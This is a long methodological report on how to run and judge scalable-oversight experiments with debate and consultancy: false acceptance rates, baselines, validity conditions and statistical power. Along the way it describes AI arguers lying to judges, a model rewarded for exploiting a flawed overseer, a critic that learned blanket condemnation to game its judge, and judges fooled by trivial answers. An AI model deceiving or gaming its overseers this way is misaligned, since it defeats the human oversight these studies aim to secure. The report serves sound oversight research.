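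They also warn of what they call implicit consultancy. Suppose a laboratory asks people to judge a debate about whether its new model is safe to release. Before the debate begins, the judges may already favour the answer they guess the model would give, because they know it is usually right about other things. An experiment that hides the model's preferred answer from its judges wouldn't measure this bias. The plan should therefore specify what the judges know about the model's answer and its usual accuracy.

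If few of the answers are wrong, judges have a realistic reason to trust the adviser, but researchers must estimate the false acceptance rate from a small part of the data. The usual form of consultancy makes half of the answers wrong, which gives researchers many chances to observe a false acceptance but gives judges no reason to trust the adviser. A team could keep the share of wrong answers low and collect more judgments.

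Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but this exploratory finding also calls for caution. The data did not support their closest registered prediction, which was that these arguments would make people better at moving towards right answers and away from wrong ones (p = 0.48).

### Does the judge reward honesty?

A false acceptance rate measured on a model's honest mistakes may say little about a model that is trying to deceive. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure whether a protocol makes honesty pay. They run it once with an AI system arguing for the true answer and once with the system arguing for the false one. The agent score difference is

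log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that)

If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means a system trying to please the judge does better by telling the truth.

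The paper's main argument against using judge accuracy as the measure relies on an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of the paper's maths questions, so a judge under OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. The agent score difference is log(1) − log(1) = 0, because the AI system would score the same if it lied.

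One experiment tested the measure on 100 school maths questions, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format, on a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the adviser, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Letting this judge ask questions seems to have helped liars more than it helped the judge. The experiment was small and used only one judge model, so the result may not hold for others.

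Judges with very different false acceptance rates can get the same score. A judge who accepts honest arguments 90% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time gets log(1.5), or 0.41. So does a judge who accepts them 30% and 20% of the time, although the first judge's false acceptance rate is three times as high. A positive score shows that honest arguments succeed more often on average, but a protocol can meet that standard even if most dishonest arguments succeed. Requiring a positive score therefore works better as an addition to a limit on false acceptances than as a replacement for one.

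Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also point out that they used ordinary models instructed to argue for a false answer. If those models are bad at lying, the protocol looks better than it is.

### How strong the arguer has to be

If a weak adversary gets only 5% of wrong answers past a judge, we can't tell whether the judge is good at spotting lies or the lies were unconvincing.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that varied the arguer's motive. The researchers trained a small language model to give clues in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A good clue leads a guesser to as many target words as possible before the guesser picks a forbidden one. The overseer was a deliberately flawed program that estimated how well each clue would do. The "negligent" version, for example, ignored two of the four forbidden words.

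In an ordinary run, the trained model's clues earned 2.78 points on average, but the negligent overseer gave them 4.22. The overseer's estimate was exactly right for 43% of the clues. The researchers then added a reward for clues that the flawed overseer scored higher than a flawless one would. The true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate fell only to 4.00 and was exactly right for 25% of the clues. The average overestimate therefore grew from 1.44 to 2.27 points, so the researchers would have underestimated the flaw if they had relied on the ordinary run alone.

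They also tried a protocol in which a second model points out forbidden words that the guesser might pick. With this help, the negligent overseer was right 91% of the time, with or without the extra incentive. The protocol didn't correct the errors of an overseer who looked at every word but underrated the danger of some. That overseer's accuracy fell from 72% to 65% when the model had an incentive to exploit it. The game is far simpler than a debate about medicine or law, but the same method applies. A protocol may work only when the model has no incentive to cheat, so the trial needs to include a model that has such an incentive.

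More attempts also make an arguer stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker looked for wrong program fixes that would pass a benchmark's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. They also report that some AI judges approve an answer that is just a colon. No sensible debater would think of trying this, but a model in training might find it by chance.

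The plan should name the arguing model and say whether the researchers trained it to persuade or only prompted it. It should also fix how long the arguer may think, how many arguments it may try out, and whether it may practise against the same judge. A validity condition can test whether the arguer is strong enough. For example, the trial could be void unless the arguer, with no opponent, gets the judge to accept at least 40% of wrong answers. If it can't do that, a low judge error rate in a debate isn't evidence that debate works.

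### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Some wrong arguments would defeat even an honest and capable opponent. In the prime-counting example from the beginning of the report, Bob can beat Alice because he can always tell which half of her claim is false. Suppose instead that Alice breaks a false claim into 100 technical steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he can't tell which. If only one is wrong and he picks at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge sees him challenge a sound step and lose.

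A debater can defend a wrong answer with an argument whose flaw is hard to find, without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after testing debate with human judges and debaters. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares it to a programmer submitting a whole task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but both the reviewer and the programmer would struggle to locate them.

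Brown-Cohen and Irving propose a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob gives each part a probability. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she earns a reward only if she is right. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, Bob can find estimates that she can beat only by luck, so on average she gains almost nothing by lying.

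With this protection, an honest Alice can win only if her conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true, and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Bob could therefore be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that suitable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but they leave open how often that happens in practice. In the comments on their post, Beth Barnes points out that the condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct.

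In the same comments, Geoffrey Irving wrote that the oversight experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An experiment can have too few suitable questions. If an obfuscated argument is possible on 2% of questions, a trial with 100 questions has a 13% chance of including no such questions. Even if it includes two and the liar wins both, accuracy falls by only two percentage points. The questions can also be of the wrong kind. When a debater can settle a dispute by quoting a sentence from a story, the liar has little opportunity to make an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

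Barnes replied that she would rather see experiments test whether well-trained, deeply engaged judges reach the right answer "with very high reliability" than whether a protocol beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The latter requires many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. This supports an absolute limit on errors, but experiments would still need many debates, because very high reliability is hard to demonstrate with a few.

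### Stating the limit as an upper bound

Suppose a team wants to show that its judge accepts fewer than 10% of wrong answers. In the trial, the judge accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers. A judge with a true acceptance rate of 10% would accept 5 or fewer in about 6% of such trials, so the low count could still reasonably be due to luck.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest true rate at which a result this good or better would still occur in 5% of experiments. If the judge accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers, the bound is 10.2%, just above the limit. If the judge accepts 4, it is 8.9%. The team can therefore set its success threshold as a count of at most 4 wrong answers accepted out of 100.

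If the judge accepts none of n wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 10% for 30 wrong answers, and getting it below 5% takes at least 59. Only wrong answers count towards n, so n is 100 in the example of 1,000 answers at the start of this section. In the Gemini pairing, where debate had its lowest false acceptance rate, the judge accepted 10 of 45 wrong answers, so the upper bound is about 35%.

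An average over all questions can still hide a type of question on which the judge is easy to fool. Here is an invented trial with 400 wrong answers:

| Question type | Wrong answers accepted | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in a text | 1 of 100 | 1% | 5% |
| Short calculations | 1 of 100 | 1% | 5% |
| Program bugs | 2 of 100 | 2% | 6% |
| Long technical arguments | 16 of 100 | 16% | 23% |
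| All types | 20 of 400 | 5% | 7% |

The judge's error rate meets a 10% limit on average but clearly exceeds it on long technical arguments. The average is the right measure if mistakes occur at random and the real questions have the same mix. But a system trying to deceive its overseer would lie only in long technical arguments, and then only the error rate on those arguments would matter. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want future work to report worst-case scores for a similar reason: a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past an overseer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

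A team can require the judge to meet the limit on each type of wrong answer separately. Like requiring people to beat two baselines, this doesn't make a bad protocol more likely to pass, but it makes a good one more likely to fail. A judge with a true error rate of 2% on every type would pass a single test about 95% of the time, but all four only about 81% of the time. The team also needs enough wrong answers of each type. With 25 per type, even a judge that made no errors would have an upper bound of 11% on its error rate for each type.

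The team has to name the types before the trial, so that nobody can redraw them around the judge's mistakes.

For a debate trial with the four types above, the commitment could read:

- **Success:** The 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate is below 10% for each type, and the upper bound on the false rejection rate is below 20% overall.
- **Failure:** The 95% lower bound on the false acceptance rate is above 10% for any type.
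- **Void:** The arguer, speaking without an opponent, gets the judge to accept fewer than 40% of wrong answers.
- **Inconclusive:** Anything else.

In the invented trial, the lower bound for long technical arguments is just above 10%, so the protocol fails, even though the judge caught 95% of the wrong answers. The bounds account only for chance in which answers the judge saw. They don't account for an arguer stronger than the one in the trial, so a team that later gets access to a more persuasive model has to run the test again.

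## What must a protocol beat, and what result counts as its failure?

Whether debate counts as a success depends on the baseline, the simpler procedure it has to beat. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers changed the baselines they tested debate against, and debate did better in most of the later studies. People who follow the field disagree about whether the researchers were learning from failures or looking for a test that debate would pass.

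### Two null results

The first two studies used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and back each argument with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well.

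Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. If the researchers had compared debate only with the story alone, they could have reported that debate raises accuracy. They also compared debate with the story and quotations together, and concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

Debaters in that study never answered each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not significant. The arguments still made no significant difference when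 the team rewarded judges more for abstaining if unsure.

### Hiding the text

In their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Judges could no longer open the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked, with a small deduction from their score. The debaters included members of a university debate team. The baseline was now consultancy, in which a single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

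Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One of the researchers later wrote in an online discussion that the human comparison had been the primary endpoint and that the team had not corrected for multiple tests. If the human comparison was the primary endpoint, the result passes the usual 5% threshold. If a gain in either comparison would have counted as success, the usual correction lowers the threshold to 2.5%, and the result fails. With a dated record of the success criterion from before the experiment, readers would have known which threshold to use.

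Another baseline is the score a judge could get without reading anything. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. Someone who gave both answers 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of human debates beat this with an average of −0.89, but the averages were −1.24 for human consultancy, −1.20 for AI debate and −1.16 for AI consultancy. Judges in those three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but long sessions and confident mistakes lowered their average scores below the baseline.

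In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the story hidden from the judges and used language models as debaters. In the main experiment, the model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 60% of the time from the question alone, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The model judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

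They also tried removing parts of the debate. Model judges did much better when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, which agrees with what Parrish and colleagues had found with people. The debaters chose those quotations to win, so competition may have helped. But much of the improvement over judges who saw only the question seems to come from the quotations, and the arguments made the wrong side more convincing.

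### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and any text that all judges may see | The value of everything debate adds, including new facts |
| Quotations only | Evidence from both sides, without arguments | The value of the arguments |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time | Protection against an adviser who may be lying |
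| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it thinks is right | The value of an opponent when the adviser is trying to be right |
| Two consultants | One adviser for each answer, neither of whom sees the other's case | The value of rebuttal, beyond hearing both sides |

The last baseline can change how much credit debate deserves. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges got easier questions right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 82.2% after reading two consultants and 73.5% after reading one. Nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. On harder questions the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%, so debate again led a single consultant by nine points, but it also led two consultants by 3.7 points.

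Assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers make its adviser wrong so often. Suppose a judge believes an adviser 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the same judge, no harder to fool, reaches

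0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 82%

A debate that brings the judge to 75% beats the assigned consultant by ten points and loses to the open one by seven.

Assigned consultancy is still useful because researchers want to know what happens when a model tries to mislead its supervisor, and they can't learn much about that from an adviser who is usually right. Accuracy under open consultancy depends largely on how much the adviser knows, as it did under OpenTrust, the imaginary protocol in which the judge always believes the AI system. But a win over assigned consultancy is evidence only that a protocol protects against liars. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy for this reason, and debate still won in three of its five pairings.

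### When the judge can see everything

The 84% in that example comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which tested debate with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The other six covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any advantage the debaters had came from ability.

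Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable, as these results for the text-only tasks show:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

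In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, every judge did better when it read the article than when it followed a debate about it with the article hidden. They write that strong evidence for debate would be a significant lead over direct answering, and ideally accuracy as high as that of judges with the article, but that "we see neither". This is a clear standard for success, but they don't say what result would have counted as failure.

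### Refinement or a search for a setting where debate wins?

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), posted on 12 April 2022, named multi-turn debate as the immediate next step. Paul Christiano, who had helped propose debate in 2018, wrote in the comments that he strongly suspected debate could handle these questions and that a failure would be a significant update. The two-turn version failed that autumn. Bowman replied that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task under these limits, and had begun a "fail-fast style search of other settings".

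A critic can say that debate's supporters named the test, then moved to an easier one after debate failed it. When the story is hidden, judges know almost nothing, so nearly any true quotation will help. The baseline also became easier to beat. Khan and colleagues report in an appendix that they had tried debate without hidden information before recommending QuALITY. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best of several simpler methods on nine of ten benchmarks. They also found no gain when a weaker model, Claude 2, judged debates between stronger models.

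The researchers have good replies to this. Christiano had also written that the debates might have to get quite complicated, and two turns may not have been enough. An experiment on oversight needs a supervisor who knows less than the system, and a judge who can skim the story may know too much. The teams also published their failures, which people looking for a flattering result usually don't do. Most importantly, one of their explanations led to a prediction that came true. Michael and colleagues attributed the null result with GPT-4 to the model's weakness as a debater and as a liar, and expected a difference between debate and consultancy to appear as models improved. Khan and colleagues then found a clear difference with stronger model debaters.

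Other explanations have less support. Michael and colleagues thought that longer debates and the judge's questions might explain why they had succeeded where the 2022 studies failed. But Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions did not improve accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one-turn and three-turn debates. Both teams used model debaters, so human debates might differ. Still, the hidden text is now the most likely reason for the different results.

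By 2024, there was good support for the claim that debate helps judges who lack facts that debaters can quote, but little for the broader claim that it helps weaker supervisors in general. So the studies look like refinement if they are meant to support the narrower claim, but like a search if the claim is still the broader one.

A better record would have made this easier to judge. Before each new setting, the team would write down why it thinks the last one failed, what that explanation predicts, and where debate should still fail if the explanation is right. An invented entry from early 2023 could read:

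The team thinks debate failed in 2022 because judges could skim the story. To test this, it will rerun the two-turn protocol on new questions, once with the story hidden and once with five minutes to read it. The baseline in both runs will be quotations alone. The team predicts that debate will beat this baseline by at least 10 points when the story is hidden and by less than 3 when judges can read it. If the gain with the story hidden is also below 3 points, the team will drop its explanation. It will publish every setting it tries, including pilots.

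This plan changes one thing at a time and keeps the old baseline, so a success would show which change made the difference. It also limits the excuses the team can make for a failure, because the team has to give up any explanation whose prediction fails.

Khan and colleagues published something close to the last part. They list the start date and purpose of seven trial experiments with human judges between 9 November and 12 December 2023. These trials produced 2,362 judgments before the final experiment began on 20 December. Debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both, so readers can see that the final result wasn't the one success among many failures. However, the list does not specify what result would have made the team give up.

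### One training run, two verdicts

The choice of outcome matters even more when researchers use debate to train a model, as in the 2018 proposal. Kenton and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment recovered 45% of the performance gap, describe their goal as producing the best possible aligned model. A team with that goal might accept a bad judge if the trained model still improves.

In 2026, four researchers reported a training run in which one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model proposed solutions to competition maths problems and another copy criticised them. A weaker 8-billion-parameter model judged whether each solution was right. The critic earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer without a critic, which they expected to be the floor, and with rewards based on the correct answers, which they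 expected to be the ceiling.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every condition, and both versions of debate ended between the floor and the ceiling, as the researchers had expected. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, general language regardless of their quality, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

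| Criterion | Verdict on the longer debate with the weaker judge |
|---|---|
| Proposed answers become more accurate than after training without a critic | Success |
| The judge's verdicts stay accurate during training | Failure |
| The critic has no incentive to make unfounded criticisms | Failure |

Someone who will use only the proposed solutions could reasonably choose the first criterion, but anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts or the critic's honesty needs the others. The proposer may have kept improving because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted, even when the judge rejected most of them. That might not last if training continued or if the critic found stronger tricks.

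The researchers write that it isn't obvious what success looks like for this kind of training. They acknowledge that they were partly aiming for a positive result, worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts, and had only one run per condition. When they used a judge as strong as the debaters, the conditions no longer differed clearly. They call the accuracy gains signs of life and say that the exploitation of the judge may be the most important observation. A confirmatory run would have to name one of these measures as the primary outcome and make the others failure criteria, so that a gain in accuracy could not hide a judge that had stopped working.

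### Failure, inconclusive and void

A trial needs three possible verdicts besides success:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Failure | The validity conditions held and the result met a failure criterion |
| Inconclusive | The validity conditions held, but the result met neither the success threshold nor a failure criterion |
| Void | A validity condition did not hold, whatever the result was |

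An inconclusive result may justify a larger trial. For failure, the published studies suggest three criteria. The thresholds here are invented.

| Failure criterion | Possible threshold | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as the arguers get stronger | Judges are at least 3 points less accurate with the stronger of two arguers | Consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study |
| The protocol does worse than direct answering | Judges are at least 2 points less accurate than when they answer alone | The direction of the result for two of four judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, with nothing hidden |
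| Wrong answers win as often as right ones | The judge accepts right answers less than 5 points more often than wrong ones | Open consultancy in the same study, where judges were equally convinced either way |

The first criterion matters most for a protocol meant for systems stronger than today's. A consultancy protocol could look good with a clumsy adviser and get worse with every new model. To apply the criterion, the team has to measure an arguer's strength separately from the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured strength by an arguer's win rate when it defends right and wrong answers equally often, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

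The third detects a judge who accepts everything. Such a judge's average accuracy can look good when a single adviser is usually right. The fault is easier to notice in a debate between one right and one wrong answer, because accuracy is only 50% when wrong answers win as often as right ones.

Validity conditions should concern things the team can check before it knows how well the protocol did. For a debate trial, it could check three:

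- The debaters know more than the judge. When they answer the questions themselves, they score at least 10 points higher than the judge does alone.
- The judge can follow a debate. In 50 practice debates where one side has a conclusive quotation, the judge picks that side at least 45 times.
- The debater with the wrong answer really defends it. It concedes in fewer than 2% of debates.

The last condition is easy to overlook because breaking it makes debate look better. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when defending a wrong answer. If the wrong side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would be useless against a model that didn't. Rewording a small part of one prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. A weak lie can have a similar effect. When GPT-4 was the consultant in Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right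 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

### How a void verdict can rescue any protocol

Nearly every debate trial has some feature that could explain a bad result. The judge may have been too weak to follow the arguments or too strong to need them, the questions too easy to leave a gap or too hard for the debaters, and the debates too short for the truth to come out or so long that they became confusing. Because these excuses come in opposite pairs, at least one will usually fit, though any of them may also be true.

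Suppose debate has no effect and a team runs ten trials, each with a standard error of 3 points. On average, five will show a gain and five a loss. The team looks closely at the five losses, finds a plausible defect in each and declares them void. It looks less closely at the five gains because they don't seem to need explaining. The five trials still counted as valid all show a gain, averaging about 2.4 points.

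Kenton and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. They used four judges on text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and they treat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative. They consider Gemma 7B probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for. Debate did worse than direct answering only with these two less informative judges.

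Setting aside Gemini Pro 1.5 is reasonable because the judge and the debaters were the same model, which anyone could have pointed out before the experiment. The reason for setting aside Gemma is weaker. It might be right, but if Gemma had gained from debate, that gain could have been cited as evidence that debate helps even very weak judges. The practice-debate test above would have settled whether to count Gemma before anyone compared debate with direct answering. Kenton and colleagues conclude only that debate has a small benefit or none, and they report results for all four judges, so readers can disagree with them about which to count.

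A team can guard against this by having someone check the validity conditions without access to the judge's accuracy in the main trial. The conditions must void successes as well as failures, so if the wrong side concedes in 10% of debates, a gain of 15 points doesn't count. The team should publish each void trial and the condition it failed, and say in advance how many void trials it will allow. After three in a row, for example, it could report that it does not yet know how to test the protocol, and stop describing it as promising until it does.

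## How large an effect is needed, from how many judgments, and when should a trial stop?

When a trial meets its validity conditions, the team still has to decide whether the effect is large enough to count as success. Suppose judges are right 3 percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy. Whether debate has worked depends on what the extra accuracy is worth. A debate needs a second arguer and takes longer to read, so a laboratory might not bother for 3 points but would for 10.

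### The smallest gain worth acting on

Statisticians call the smallest difference that would change a decision the smallest effect size of interest. Statistical significance is a separate threshold that concerns only whether luck could explain the difference. If judges reach 60% accuracy after consultancy and 61% after debate, the difference becomes significant at about 18,400 verdicts per condition, which a team with AI judges can easily collect. With 30 verdicts per condition, even a difference between 60% and 80% is not significant.

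A textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, illustrates both problems with an example in which researchers want to show that tiring people out by having them carry heavy boxes doesn't affect their mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale is too small to matter. The tired group scores 0.32 points lower. With 15 people per group, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the researchers can't rule out either zero difference or one large enough to matter. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.50 to −0.14. The difference is now statistically significant, but the researchers can also conclude that it is too small to matter.

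An oversight team can choose the smallest gain that counts as success based on cost or on the gap it wants to close. Suppose judges are 60% accurate after consultancy and 80% accurate when they read the whole text. With consultancy as the floor, a 10-point gain closes half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. The examples below use a 10-point gain.

### Success, failure or no verdict

Once the team has chosen the smallest gain that matters, here 10, it can judge the result by checking whether the confidence interval includes 0 and whether it reaches 10.

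| 95% interval for debate's gain, in points | What the team can rule out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | No gain | Success: debate helps, possibly by 10 points or more |
| −6 to 8 | A gain of 10 | Failure: any gain is too small |
| 2 to 8 | Both | Failure: the gain is real but too small |
| −2 to 12 | Neither | No verdict |

A team that used only a significance test would treat the intervals −6 to 8 and −2 to 12 alike, since neither result is significant. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect.

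Several standard tests correspond to such readings of an interval:

- **Minimum-effect test:** the whole interval lies above the smallest gain, so the gain is large enough to matter.
- **Equivalence test:** the whole interval lies between two limits, such as −3 and 3 points, so any difference is too small to matter in either direction. This test normally uses a 90% interval, because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.
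- **Non-inferiority test:** the whole interval lies above a single lower limit, so the new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one.

A tutorial by Isager describes three-sided testing, which checks simultaneously whether an effect lies significantly below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter. It does not raise error rates or reduce power compared with an equivalence test alone.

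Non-inferiority is the right claim for a protocol that uses fewer resources, such as a debate of one round instead of three. A team should first decide how much accuracy it would give up, perhaps 3 points, and then check that the interval for the difference in accuracy excludes a larger loss.

### What 507 human judgments can support

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The study had 507 participants in five conditions. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. In two conditions, people also discussed the question with others after giving their second answer, but the table leaves those discussions out.

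| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |
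| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 1.0 |

The 0.028 comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their minds. If debate didn't favour the truth, they would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would be rare (p is about 0.003). Carro and colleagues then applied the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The result remained significant, so it is good evidence that these debates moved people towards the truth.

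It is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. One condition can improve significantly while another does not, even if the difference between them is not significant. Carro and colleagues report no direct comparison between debate and consultancy for their human judges, but readers can calculate one from the published counts. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, with a 95% interval from −6 to 24 (p is about 0.24). The change in accuracy favored debate by 18.8 points, with an interval from 2 to 36 (p is about 0.03, before any correction).

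Both analyses are defensible but lead to different verdicts. Comparing changes accounts for the different starting points, but people in the debate condition started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. The paper doesn't mention a preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the team had chosen one of these comparisons in advance.

The 16-point gain in the abstract is also the largest of three. People in the two discussion conditions had read the same kind of debate and answered the same question again, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people, 58 changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a gain of about 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 16. This pooled result is stronger evidence that debate helps, but the estimated gain is smaller. The pooling is itself an analysis chosen after the fact, and even with all 324 people, final accuracy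 after debate is not significantly higher than after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit transfers to related questions, citing the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% with p = 1.0. In that condition, people answered a different question after the debate, so nobody could count who had changed their mind. The p-value comes from testing whether 58.4% is above the 50% expected from guessing. Uncorrected, it would be about 0.14. The correction multiplies it by the number of tests and caps the result at 1, which gives the reported 1.0.

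The p-value of 1.0 here gives no grounds for claiming transfer, but it doesn't mean that transfer is impossible or even unlikely. The 95% interval for accuracy on the related questions runs from 49% to 67%, which includes both guessing and a large benefit. Significance is also hard to reach with a group of this size, and the 57.6% in the main debate condition isn't significantly above 50% either.

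The other argument for transfer is that people did about as well on related questions as on the debated ones, with a difference of 0.8 points. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3, so accuracy on related questions could be 13 points lower, which is most of the 16-point gain. The experiment is therefore inconclusive about transfer. A team would need about 1,500 people per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy on related questions is at most 5 points lower, if there is really no difference.

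Some of this was foreseeable. The team calculated that it needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs, but that calculation doesn't cover a comparison between debate and consultancy. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, the difference in final accuracy would have to be about 21 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

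The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. When too many people in a condition held the same prior belief, the team removed some at random. These are ordinary decisions, but a plan should set the minimum completion time and the rule for balancing the groups before anyone sees the answers.

### How many judgments?

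The chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size is its power. To compare two accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, a team needs roughly this many independent verdicts per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For consultancy at 60% and debate at 70%, the formula gives

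7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

A gain of 5 points, from 60% to 65%, would take 1,468 verdicts per condition, and a gain of 20 points only 79.

The 80% power target is a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. According to *Error control*, another chapter of the same textbook, Cohen treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect, and hoped researchers would ignore the convention whenever they had a reason to choose another value. A team that will drop a protocol after one bad trial has such a reason, and it needs 473 verdicts per condition for 90% power.

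The 353 verdicts are enough to detect that debate helps but not to show that it helps by a particular amount. The table gives the chance of success under three possible rules if the true gain is exactly 10 points.

| Rule for success, with 353 verdicts per condition | Observed gain needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The interval lies above 0 | 7 points | 80% |
| The observed gain is at least 10 points | 10 points | 50% |
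| The interval lies above 5 points | 12 points | 29% |

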